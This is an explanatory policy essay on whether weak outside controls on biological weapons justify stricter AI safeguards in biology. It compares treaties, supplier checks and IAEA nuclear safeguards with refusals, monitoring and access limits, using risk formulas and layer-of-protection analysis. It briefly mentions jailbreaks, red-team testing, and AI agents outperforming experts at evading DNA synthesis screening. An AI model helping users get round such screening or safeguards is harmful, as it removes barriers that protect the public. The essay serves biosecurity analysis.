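# Do weaker controls on biological weapons justify stricter AI safeguards for biology?

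## What is being compared, and what does the argument claim?

Before an AI company releases a large new model, it usually tests whether the model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The results are often inconclusive. In 2025, several major developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A company in this position must decide, for each kind of weapon, how much proof of safety to demand before it lets the public use a model freely.

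AI safeguards could be equally strict for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, or they could be stricter for biology. The argument for stricter biology safeguards is that inspectors, licensing offices and suppliers already hinder anyone seeking a nuclear or chemical weapon, while someone seeking a biological weapon faces far fewer obstacles. This argument depends less on AI itself than on how well treaties, material controls and commercial checks work, and whether a safeguard inside an AI system can make up for the ones that work badly.

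### The weapons and the defences against them

Chemical weapons poison people with substances such as chlorine or nerve agents. Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms, such as bacteria and viruses, or the toxins that organisms produce. Some of these diseases spread from person to person. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Nuclear weapons release energy by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and building one requires fissile material, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

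Policy documents, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, often group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under the heading CBRN, but controlling them presents very different problems. Fissile material comes from a small number of large facilities. Many precursors, the chemicals used to make weapon agents, have ordinary industrial uses. Pathogens occur in nature and multiply. Radiological weapons hardly figure in the argument about outside controls, which compares the other three.

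A defence layer is any control that can stop an attempt to obtain or use a weapon, such as an inspection, an export licence or a supplier's check on a customer. More than 50 experts discussed such layers at a Washington roundtable in June 2025, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) arranges the ones for biology along the path from idea to attack. The upstream layers are limits on what AI models will do and on access to information. The midstream layers are checks at companies that supply materials and services, such as firms that make DNA to order. The downstream layers are systems that detect and respond to outbreaks. The research organisation RAND has a similar list, which Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* gives as access restriction, precursor screening, misuse detection, and deterrence and response. RAND warns that no single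 safeguard is enough, and the roundtable's participants called safeguards on models necessary but insufficient. Hardly anyone proposes to rely on AI safeguards alone, so the dispute is about how much to rely on them relative to the other layers.

"Outside defences" here means every layer of defence except those that developers build into or around AI systems. The word "safeguards" also has an older meaning in the nuclear field, where it refers to the system by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for nuclear material and inspects the places that hold it. Nuclear safeguards are one form of verification, which is the use of inspections, measurements or records to check whether a state is meeting its treaty obligations.

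### What an AI safeguard does

An AI safeguard is a measure a developer uses to keep a model from helping with weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles severe risks, describes three things a developer might try to show about its protection against malicious users. The first is that the model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a refusal. The second is that monitoring catches users before the harm grows too large. The third is that the developer gives access only to people it has reason to trust.

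These measures can substitute for one another. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that has the same weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour) as its main model, GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%. To compensate for the looser refusals, OpenAI supplies the model only to approved organisations, which must show a legitimate purpose and control who uses it. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) treats this trust-based access as a safeguard alongside the model's behaviour.

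All of this assumes that the developer still runs the model. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can download them and the developer can no longer enforce anything. Bengio and colleagues note that users can remove many safeguards from such open-weight models. They also cite a survey of 375 specialised AI tools for biology, which found that only 3% had any safeguards.

### How much help do the models give?

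The value of any AI safeguard depends on uplift, which is how much AI help raises a person's chance of success above what their other resources would give them. If a model is no more help than a textbook and a search engine, its refusal doesn't prevent any harm.

AI models do very well on written tests. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Evidence from laboratory work is less clear. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews a randomised study of 153 people in which access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, though they made modest progress on intermediate steps. In another study, limited to work at a computer, novices with AI help were 4.16 times more accurate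 than novices with the internet alone. A lack of hands-on skill may not fully explain why novices struggled in the laboratory. RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, analysed transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire. If bad advice contributed to the novices' failures, better models could change the result.

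Direct tests of AI help with weapons are hard to run. Bengio and colleagues explain that a realistic study could break national security laws or weapons treaties, and that its results might be dangerous to publish. Researchers therefore tend to use harmless proxy tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and then have to guess how far the findings apply to weapons. Governments keep much of the relevant data classified. Experts disagree about whether AI mostly enables novices or makes existing experts faster.

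Evaluators have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones, so the smaller number of warnings about chemistry may partly reflect fewer tests. The Federation of American Scientists cautions against both mistaking impressive outputs for real capability and assuming that today's bottlenecks will last.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Because the evidence is this thin, a developer's rule for handling doubt often decides whether it applies safeguards. Ruling in means applying them only once tests have shown a dangerous capability, while ruling out means applying them until tests have shown that the capability is absent. Suppose that, after testing, a developer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that its model could give a novice serious help. It would release the model without special measures if it were ruling in, but would apply safeguards if it were ruling out.

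Anthropic followed the stricter rule in 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. Its tests had found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but the company could not rule out that further testing would find some. The rule also extends beyond biology. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cybersecurity capabilities in an upcoming model.

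The way a developer scores a test can also reflect this choice. On the biological risk test mentioned above, GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, just below the 80% that OpenAI treats as an indication of high capability. OpenAI also calculates a second score that counts every refusal as correct, to allow for ability that safety training may be hiding, and on that score the model reached 85.0%. With this adjustment it passed the threshold on three of four evaluations, Infobae reports, and OpenAI kept it in the high category. Counting refusals as correct means assuming the model is capable when there is doubt, as the ruling-out approach does.

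Ruling in will sometimes lead a developer to release a dangerous model without protection, while ruling out will sometimes lead it to restrict a harmless one. Unnecessary restrictions mostly affect scientists, doctors and students whose legitimate questions the model refuses. Differential precaution is the policy of demanding stronger evidence of safety, or stronger AI safeguards, in one weapon domain than in another, and accepting that the resulting harms will differ between them. A developer could rule out in biology and rule in for chemistry, or apply the same rule to both and put stricter filters on biology.

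### The argument in four premises

The case for differential precaution that starts from outside defences needs four premises:

1. Outside defences against nuclear and chemical weapons are strong.
2. Outside defences against biological weapons are weak.
3. An AI safeguard is worth more where the other layers are weak.
4. AI safeguards can in fact carry the extra load.

From these it would follow that developers should take heavier AI precaution in biology than in the nuclear and chemical domains.

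Parts of this reasoning already appear in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it moved nuclear and radiological capabilities out of the set it tracks most closely and into a category for further research. It mentioned physical barriers, such as access to fissile material, and legal controls on information and equipment. The same document warns that the worst biological threats could cause millions of deaths with "few available societal safeguards". OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May. However, OpenAI's reasoning fits the four premises only loosely. It set nuclear capabilities apart partly because nobody can study them fully outside a classified setting, and it puts chemical weapons in the same tracked category as biological ones. How developers' thresholds relate to outside defences is a separate question.

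The premises about existing controls are claims about institutions, most obviously treaties. Chan and colleagues point out that the Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons but has no verification protocol. They contrast it with the IAEA's accounting and inspection of nuclear material and with the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, which one member state can demand of another. But treaties are only one layer of control. A system that would expose a government's weapons programme might fail to detect five people working in a rented building, so controls can only be called strong or weak against a particular kind of actor.

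The premise about value is that an AI safeguard adds more when other safeguards are weaker. A chatbot's refusal changes little if a supplier would have turned the attacker away anyway, but it may be the only barrier if nobody else would have noticed the attacker. The exact calculation has some complications.

People who find that intuition compelling may not examine the last premise closely enough. A large gap shows how useful a good AI safeguard would be, but not that anyone can build one, and researchers have found ways past the filters on existing models. Outsiders also have trouble checking the developers' work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, and finds no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour in AI systems before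 it happens.

There are other reasons to be especially careful with biology that don't depend on the state of the treaties. One is that a contagious disease may kill far more people than a chemical release. OpenAI gives the higher potential severity of biological threats as its reason for prioritizing biological evaluations over chemical ones.

### Four tests of a defence layer

Comparing an inspectorate with a content filter requires asking the same questions about both, starting with whom and what each covers. A treaty binds the states that have joined it, a supplier's check applies to that supplier's customers, and an AI safeguard applies to the users of one company's models. Coverage can also fail because insiders, as Chan and colleagues observe, may bypass the authorisation and monitoring that would stop a stranger.

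The next factor is a layer's pass rate, the share of attempted violations that get past it. For most layers nobody knows this number, since successful evasions tend to stay hidden. AI refusals are easier to measure. *SecureBio's Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a set of 542 prompts, sorted by risk, that the organisation now puts to many models at regular intervals, because the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. One Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign prompts to 57% in early November 2026. That change means fewer false alarms, which also belong in the assessment. The US government's BioWatch programme, which monitors the air of cities for biological agents, lost much of its credibility because naturally occurring microbes kept setting it off. A refusal rate on a fixed list of prompts also overstates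 the protection, since a determined person will rephrase and try again.

Catching a violation achieves little if nothing happens afterwards. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. A block ends those people's access to one company's product, but they keep whatever laboratory, training and colleagues they had unless someone refers the case to an authority that can investigate. An inspectorate that finds undeclared material can set off a diplomatic crisis, and police can make arrests, but either may also do nothing.

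The remaining test is whether the layer fails independently of AI. Engineers call it common-cause failure when several layers fail together for the same reason, and two layers with the same weakness protect little better than one. Advances in AI could cause such a failure. Chan and colleagues describe research in which protein-design software produced variants of dangerous proteins that the checks on DNA orders did not reliably detect, although revised checks did much better. By contrast, a more capable chatbot does not make enriched uranium available to buy. AI safeguards may also do poorly on this test, because a trick that gets past a model's refusals could get past the filters around it too.

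## How does the strength of other defences change the value of an AI safeguard?

A short formula can show how much more an AI safeguard is worth where other defences are weak. It must count only people who would succeed with a model's help but fail without it, and whom suppliers, inspectors or police would not stop.

### The harm a safeguard prevents in a year

Let N be the number of attempts each year by people who could use the model. If there were no other layers of defence, a share k of these attempts would succeed with the model's help but fail without it, so k is one measure of uplift. The other layers let through a share q of those attempts, which is their combined pass rate. A model that answered every question would therefore cause N × k × q extra successes a year.

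Now suppose the developer adds a safeguard that stops a share a of the attempts that depend on the model. If each success causes an average loss L, counted in deaths or in money, the safeguard prevents a yearly harm of

V = N × k × q × a × L

Because the terms multiply, a safeguard is twice as valuable where twice as many attempts get past all the other defences. The formula leaves out attacks by people who need no AI help, since refusing them changes nothing. It also leaves out the harm of refusing legitimate users, which a developer would have to weigh against V. That harm may well be greater in biology, where many people have ordinary reasons to ask about pathogens.

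Nobody has reliable figures for N or k in any weapon domain, so the formula is a poor way to predict deaths. It is better for comparing two domains, because any quantity that is the same in both cancels out.

### An invented example

In each of two imaginary domains, there are ten attempts a year and k is 0.01, so one attempt every ten years depends on AI help. Domain A has two outside layers that each stop 90% of the attempts that reach them, so 1% get through. Domain B's two outside layers stop 50% and 20%, so 40% get through. All the numbers in the table are invented or calculated from invented ones.

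| | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of the outside layers (q) | 1% | 40% |
| AI-dependent successes with no AI safeguard | one in 1,000 years | one in 25 years |
| Successes prevented per year by a safeguard that stops 90% | 0.0009 | 0.036 |
| Share the safeguard may miss, if one success in 100,000 years is tolerable | 1 in 100 | 1 in 4,000 |

The same safeguard is worth 40 times more in domain B, whatever the values of a and L, as long as they are the same in both domains.

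The last row shows how effective the safeguard must be. To reduce successes to one in 100,000 years, it must cut their rate by a factor of 100 in domain A and 4,000 in domain B. A safeguard that missed 1 attempt in 100 would just meet the target in A, but in B it would leave one success every 2,500 years, which is 40 times the target rate.

If society accepted a looser target of one success in 500 years, domain A would need no AI safeguard, while domain B would still need one that missed no more than 1 attempt in 20. Setting safeguards therefore requires deciding how much risk is tolerable, as well as comparing the domains' defences. Depending on that decision, the domain with weaker defences may need only a slightly better filter than the other, or it may need a filter when the other needs none.

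The example also makes the argument's fourth premise look harder to support. Weak outside defences make an AI safeguard more valuable, but they also raise the standard it has to meet. A developer may be unable to build one that misses only 1 attempt in 4,000.

### The same arithmetic in chemical plants

Engineers in the chemical process industry use almost the same calculation, called layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), to decide how reliable a plant's safety equipment must be. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), companies developed it in the 1990s as a simplified tool that relies on conservative rules and order-of-magnitude estimates. An analyst picks one accident, such as petrol overflowing from a storage tank, and estimates how often a possible cause occurs, such as a level gauge sticking. The analyst multiplies that frequency by the probability that each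 protection layer fails when needed, and compares the result with a tolerable rate for the accident.

If the result is too high, the size of the excess determines how reliable an extra layer must be. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, describes how to convert the required reduction in risk into a permitted probability of failure for an automatic safety system. The figures of 1 in 100 and 1 in 4,000 came from the same conversion. In *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the British guidance for fuel depots, the normal convention is to consider all the other layers before deciding whether a plant needs an automatic system. In the invented example, the AI safeguard corresponds to that automatic system, and the outside defences are the layers considered first.

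The guidance also treats catastrophic environmental harm as unacceptable if it is expected more than once in 10,000 years, and as broadly acceptable if it is expected less than once in a million years. Between those rates, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. One success in 100,000 years falls in the middle of that range, although nobody has agreed on a comparable figure for weapons.

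LOPA became more widely used at British fuel depots after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield depot in England. A task group of industry representatives and regulators suggested it as a more consistent way to set reliability requirements, according to *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The review examined a sample of these analyses and found that operators had not identified every event that could start an overflow, so they may have underestimated how often the protection layers would have to work. Anyone estimating N for weapons has the same problem with far less data.

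### What counts as a separate layer

Multiplying the layers' pass rates gives the overall pass rate only if the layers are independent. AIChE's *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* defines an independent layer as a device, system or action that can stop the accident regardless of what started it and what the other layers do. To qualify, a layer also needs attributes such as reliability, secure access and control over later changes to it.

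Under the fuel-storage guidance's shorter test, a layer must be effective, independent and auditable. To be effective, it must detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. An alarm on its own isn't a layer, because someone still has to close a valve. Nor is an AI monitoring system that flags a dangerous conversation if the model has already answered and nobody reads the flag.

In the simplest form of LOPA, the analyst must count two proposed layers as one if they use the same sensor, valve or operator. Refusal training and an output filter would therefore count as one layer if both depended on the same underlying model to recognise a harmful request. Auditing requires operators to keep testing each layer to check that its performance hasn't degraded. SecureBio's repeated tests of the same prompts do something similar for AI refusals, though people outside the developer can see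 only how the finished product behaves.

Under the guidance, an operator may claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from an automatic protection system that doesn't comply with the relevant engineering standard. If the same limit applied to the AI safeguards in the invented example, there would be one success in 10,000 years in domain A and one in 250 years in domain B, so neither domain would reach the target. The rule is a convention for plant equipment, and the right limit for AI may be higher or lower. But it gives some idea of how much evidence engineers would want before believing a claim of 1 miss in 4,000.

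The comparison with chemical plants is limited because attackers, unlike a sticking gauge, act deliberately. They look for the weakest layer and can also choose which weapon to pursue. If some choose domain B because its defences are weak, N is higher there, and the safeguard is worth more than 40 times as much in B as in A.

### When layers fail together

The 1% pass rate in domain A assumes that one layer's failure makes the other's no more likely. Suppose instead that some shared cause defeats both layers 5% of the time, and that they work independently the other 95%. The pass rate becomes

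q = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

or about 6%. The ratio between the domains falls from 40 to about 7. The AI safeguard in domain A may now miss only about 1 attempt in 600, where previously it could miss 1 in 100.

The same 5% would hardly matter in domain B, where it would raise the pass rate from 40% to 43%. Common-cause failure matters most for defences that look strong, because their apparent strength comes from multiplying several small probabilities. The European standard that the fuel-storage guidance relies on, BS EN 61511-1, therefore requires designers to check that common-cause failures are unlikely enough compared with the protection they want to claim. This matters for the first premise of the argument, because listing five impressive controls on nuclear material does not show that the pass rate is tiny unless someone has also looked for ways all five could fail at once.

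A single cause can defeat several defences at once. An insider may be able to get round several checks. A civil war could remove guards, record-keepers and border officials together. A government that wants a weapon may control the office that issues the licences.

Differences in skill between attackers have a similar effect. Suppose each layer stops 90% of attempts, but the 10% that get past the first layer all come from well-prepared people who also get past the second. Then 10% of attempts get past both layers, even though each layer has the same record as before. A layer's average performance is therefore a poor guide to how well it would stop the people most likely to succeed.

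AI can also be the shared cause. On ABC-Bench, a benchmark that Chan and colleagues review, every AI agent tested outperformed the median human expert on tasks that included evading synthesis screening. If a model helps people get past outside checks as well as with the science, q should be the pass rate for attempts with AI help, which may be higher than the rate in past records. The formula also leaves out people who could make a weapon unaided but whom a supplier would otherwise catch. They don't count towards k, yet an AI safeguard that withholds advice on evasion might still stop them.

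The AI safeguard can also share a weakness with the outside layers. OpenAI supplies GPT-Rosalind-6 only to approved organisations, and suppliers of biological materials may rely on a customer's affiliation too. If both accept the same false credential, the developer's check adds little to the supplier's. Multiplying by *a* would then overstate what the safeguard prevents, because most of the people it stops are people the supplier would have stopped anyway.

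### Weak defences and severe outcomes

Weak defences and potentially terrible consequences are separate reasons for being strict about biology, though they are easy to confuse. In the formula, q represents how weak the defences are and L represents how bad the consequences could be. Because the two are multiplied, a high value of one can make up for a low value of the other.

Suppose 40% of attempts get past the defences in one domain and each success kills 100 people. In a second domain, 1% get through and each success kills 100,000. The expected deaths per AI-dependent attempt are 40 in the first domain and 1,000 in the second, so the safeguard is worth 25 times more in the second, even though the defences there are stronger.

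States control radioactive sources less tightly than fissile material, partly because hospitals and industry use so many of them, but a radiological weapon, which scatters radioactive material, would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear explosion. The weaker controls are a reason for stricter AI safeguards on radiological questions than on nuclear ones, but the smaller losses make it less clear that they should be stricter. If radiological attempts were 100 times more likely to get past the other defences but the average loss were 10,000 times lower, a radiological safeguard would be worth a hundredth as much as a nuclear one, other things being equal.

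Other things may not be equal. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, found that an unreleased model materially improved non-experts' written attack plans only in the radiological domain, so k may be higher there as well. In response to this measured uplift, Amazon, whose researchers led the study, added extra safeguards for that domain before wider deployment. Those safeguards would have made sense however strong or weak the outside controls were.

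OpenAI began tracking radiological capabilities less closely, citing barriers that included access to fissile material, but a radiological weapon doesn't need fissile material. The decision is easier to defend if radiological losses would be comparatively small, but that argument concerns the size of the loss, L, rather than the strength of the defences.

In biology, both reasons are supposed to apply at once, which makes it hard to tell how much of the case for stricter AI safeguards depends on weak defences. Different measures affect q and L. Better checks by suppliers would lower q and remove part of the case for stricter safeguards, but they wouldn't limit how far a disease could spread after a successful attack. Anyone who mainly worries about severity would therefore still want the strict safeguards. L is also an average, and for a contagious disease a few enormous outbreaks could account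 for most of it, so an estimate based on the typical biological attack could be much too low.

### When a safeguard is worth almost nothing

If a missing material blocks every attempt, q and V are both zero. For example, an AI safeguard against explaining how to build a nuclear weapon would prevent no attack by someone who cannot get fissile material, even if the model could explain it very well and a successful attack would cause huge losses.

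In practice V would be near zero rather than exactly zero, because material can go missing and some states make their own.

V also falls to almost nothing when the same help is freely available elsewhere. If a textbook or another company's model would help as much, a user who gets a refusal can use that instead. The attempt doesn't depend on the first model, so it shouldn't count towards k for that model. This can make a safeguard worthless even where the outside defences are very weak. For example, a 40% pass rate doesn't strengthen the case for a filter on one chatbot if an equally capable open-weight model will answer the question.

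If three companies have equally capable models and two of the models answer everything, a safeguard on the third prevents almost nothing. If the other two refuse reliably, the safeguard may prevent a great deal, because an attacker has no other model that will help. Each company could truthfully say that its own safeguard would achieve little while the others had none, and all three would then go without.

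A model's marginal risk is the risk its release adds beyond that of the alternatives people already have. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) discusses marginal risk for open-weight models and warns against using the idea carelessly. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the one before, the small increases can add up to a large one without any single release looking unacceptable. The report proposes first setting a stable level of tolerable risk and measuring against that. It also notes that better outside defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve, which in the formula means lowering q while k rises.

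### How the marginal-risk framework treats existing defences

A more detailed method comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, and the paper asks how much risk it adds to publish their weights. It sets out six steps for any particular kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat and who might carry it out.
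2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence of extra risk from open models.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against that extra risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The third step covers roughly what q measures, and the fourth covers k. Existing defences matter because they may already deal with the new threat. The paper gives the example of spear-phishing, in which criminals send emails tailored to a particular victim. Filters in email services and operating systems can catch these emails whether a person or a model wrote them, so making them easier to write need not lead to more successful fraud. For sexual images made without the subject's consent, Kapoor and colleagues find considerable extra risk and no prospect of a good defence. They reach different conclusions about the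 same technology partly because the existing defences differ. Differential precaution would likewise treat weapons differently depending on the other defences against them.

The framework does not place biology among the poorly defended cases. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete, including a 2023 study of biological weapons by Gopal and colleagues. That study described some obstacles, such as the small number of people with the necessary skills, but did not mention controls on buying raw materials or on benchtop DNA synthesisers. It also didn't compare the model's help with what people could find on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues say these gaps don't make the study wrong, but do mean that it can't, by itself, establish that open models add to the risk.

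This criticism is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who claims that outside defences make an AI safeguard unnecessary. Naming a control doesn't establish its pass rate. Analysts using the framework assess how effective the defences are, but it has no method for combining their assessments into a number, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be used to weigh the extra risk against the benefits of release. Their conclusions about particular risks also date from early 2024, when models were much less capable. The fifth step at least requires analysts to look ahead, since new defences may lower q while new models raise k.

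### How misuse safety cases estimate the quantities

Some researchers have tried to estimate these quantities in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't give dangerous help, so k is close to zero. Once the model can give such help, the developer needs a control case, which argues that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

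Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a control case for a hypothetical developer. They consider novices with less than $30,000, and count an attempt only if someone spends more than two weeks on it. Their model estimates the yearly risk from such people as

R = N × L × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where N and L have the same meanings as before, except that N counts only these attempts. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t. The integral is therefore the average chance of success per attempt. The developer estimates R for a world without the AI model and again for a world with the model and its safeguards, and subtracts the first from the second to find how much risk the release adds. V is a different subtraction. It is the risk with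 an unprotected model minus the risk with a protected one.

Clymer and colleagues assume that an attacker can eventually get past the safeguard, but that doing so takes time and some people will give up. The share of attempts it stops is therefore not fixed. Suppose, as an invented example, that a project takes 200 hours with an unprotected model and getting round the safeguard takes another 600. If 20% of would-be attackers will spend 200 hours but only 2% will spend 800, the safeguard stops 90% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. On this view, a safeguard with known holes can still be valuable if the holes are slow to find.

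To measure the delay, the developer pays a red team of testers to try to get harmful requests past the safeguards. The team records how long this takes, and the developer grades each answer by how much of the unprotected model's help it provides. A separate test estimates how long a banned user would need to regain access, and the developer adds this time to the total.

The red team can measure something close to a, but the other inputs, including N and L, rest much more on expert judgement. Experts in the particular threat estimate the number of attempts, the damage from a success, the time people would invest and their chance of success without AI. They use tests of the AI model's capabilities to estimate how much it would raise that chance if unprotected. Clymer and colleagues call their own model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally better than no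 model. They suggest choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

The model has no separate term for outside defences. Clymer and colleagues say that measures to make society more resilient would lower either the damage from a success or the probability of success, with or without AI. p(t) therefore includes the effect of suppliers' checks on customers, along with the attacker's skill and the difficulty of the task. This causes no mathematical problem, but it hides the quantity that matters most for differential precaution. A reader who saw only the final estimate couldn't tell whether the risk was low because the safeguard was good or because the experts had assumed that suppliers would catch most attackers. If suppliers later relaxed their checks, the estimate would be wrong even though the AI model hadn't changed.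 Separating q from the rest of p(t) would make the assumption about suppliers explicit.

The model also covers a safeguard that suddenly stops working, as might happen if someone discovered and shared a universal jailbreak, a method that gets any question past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues simulated this and found that, with their example values, the risk took three months to cross the tolerable limit, because novices need time to complete a project. The developer in their example promises to respond within one month by repairing the safeguards or restricting access. If outside defences were weaker, the risk would cross the limit sooner, because more of the newly assisted attempts would succeed. A developer that relied heavily on its AI safeguard in biology might therefore need a faster response as well as a better filter. Clymer and colleagues say their approach is hard to justify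 for threats where a few answers are enough to cause great harm, because even a day could be too long to respond.

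## How well do nuclear safeguards and material controls work?

A model's refusal prevents little harm if the person asking can't get highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Most people can't get these materials because they are very hard to make, and because governments and inspectors watch the few organisations that can make them. The materials would be just as hard to make without inspectors, so inspectors provide only part of the protection.

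Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope used in uranium bombs, and enrichment plants raise that share. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5% or less, while weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235. Plutonium forms inside reactors and must then be separated from intensely radioactive spent fuel. Producing either material requires large, expensive plants and specialised equipment, and so far only states have produced enough for a weapon.

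Nuclear material also suits bookkeeping. Inspectors can weigh it, measure its enrichment and seal its container. It doesn't multiply, so if someone steals a kilogram, the stock falls a kilogram short of the records. Nuclear safeguards depend on this property and work best where the records were accurate from the start.

### From declaration to yearly conclusion

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, lets five members keep nuclear weapons for the time being: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and each must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which places all of its peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

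A state first declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has, where it keeps it and how each facility is designed. Inspectors can plan their measurements far better before a plant is finished, so a rule called modified Code 3.1 requires the state to send design information as soon as it decides to build a facility or authorises construction. The older rule normally required this only 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived. Iran is the only country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and significant nuclear activities that does not apply the newer rule, according to the IAEA's June 2026 report on the country, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*.

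Next comes accounting. Operators keep a ledger for each part of a plant, and from time to time they stop and measure what is actually there. The comparison is simple:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 4,000 kg and ships 3,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left, but the operator measures 590 kg. The 10 kg gap might be a theft, but if the measurements of incoming material could be wrong by 0.5%, that error alone could reach 20 kg, so the gap doesn't establish that any was stolen. These figures are invented, but large plants that handle material in loose form do have this problem. Accounting is much more exact for things that inspectors can count, such as fuel rods and sealed containers.

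Seals and cameras make up for some of this uncertainty. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera records what moved in the meantime. If both are intact, inspectors don't have to measure everything again. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If it is lost, inspectors may have to take the whole inventory again.

Inspectors then visit to check the ledger against the material, take samples, examine the seals and compare the building with the design the state declared. Once a year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state, and the wording depends on how much the agency could see.

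### How much material, and how fast?

The IAEA can't account for every gram, so it uses a unit called the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material for which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20% or more). In the invented plant above, the missing 10 kg would be more than one significant quantity, and measurement error could hide two significant quantities.

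The timeliness goal sets how soon inspectors should be able to detect that a significant quantity is missing. It is shorter for material that a state could quickly turn into a weapon. The goal for highly enriched uranium is one month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a letter that July. Inspectors who detected a loss after a year might be too late, even if their findings were entirely accurate.

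Checks on declared material do not detect material that a state never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared activities. The main response was the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information about a state's nuclear activities and gives inspectors access to more places, including some that hold no declared material. The protocol is voluntary. Without it, the agency can often say that the declared material is all there, but has much less basis for saying that there is no other material.

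### What the inspectors cover

In 2024 the IAEA applied nuclear safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Its conclusions for that year varied widely.

| States | Number | What the IAEA concluded for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
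| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement, no Additional Protocol | 31 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated small quantities protocol | 15 | No conclusion |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | The particular items under safeguards stayed in peaceful use |
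| The five recognised nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material in selected facilities stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow |

The strongest conclusion therefore covered 75 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements, or about 41%. Many of the others have little or no nuclear material, so this share makes coverage look weaker than it is. The small quantities protocol exempts such states from much of the normal safeguards routine. In 2005 the IAEA's 35-nation Board of Governors decided that the protocol's original text was a weakness in the system and approved a stricter one. Nearly two decades later, 15 states still had the old text. Saudi Arabia gave up its small quantities protocol only in 2024.

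The bottom two rows of the table matter more. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states choose which facilities to offer for inspection, and the agency doesn't verify the material in their weapons programmes or in those of India, Israel and Pakistan. Inspectors therefore can't check most of the world's military stocks of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and only the governments that own them can say whether any is missing.

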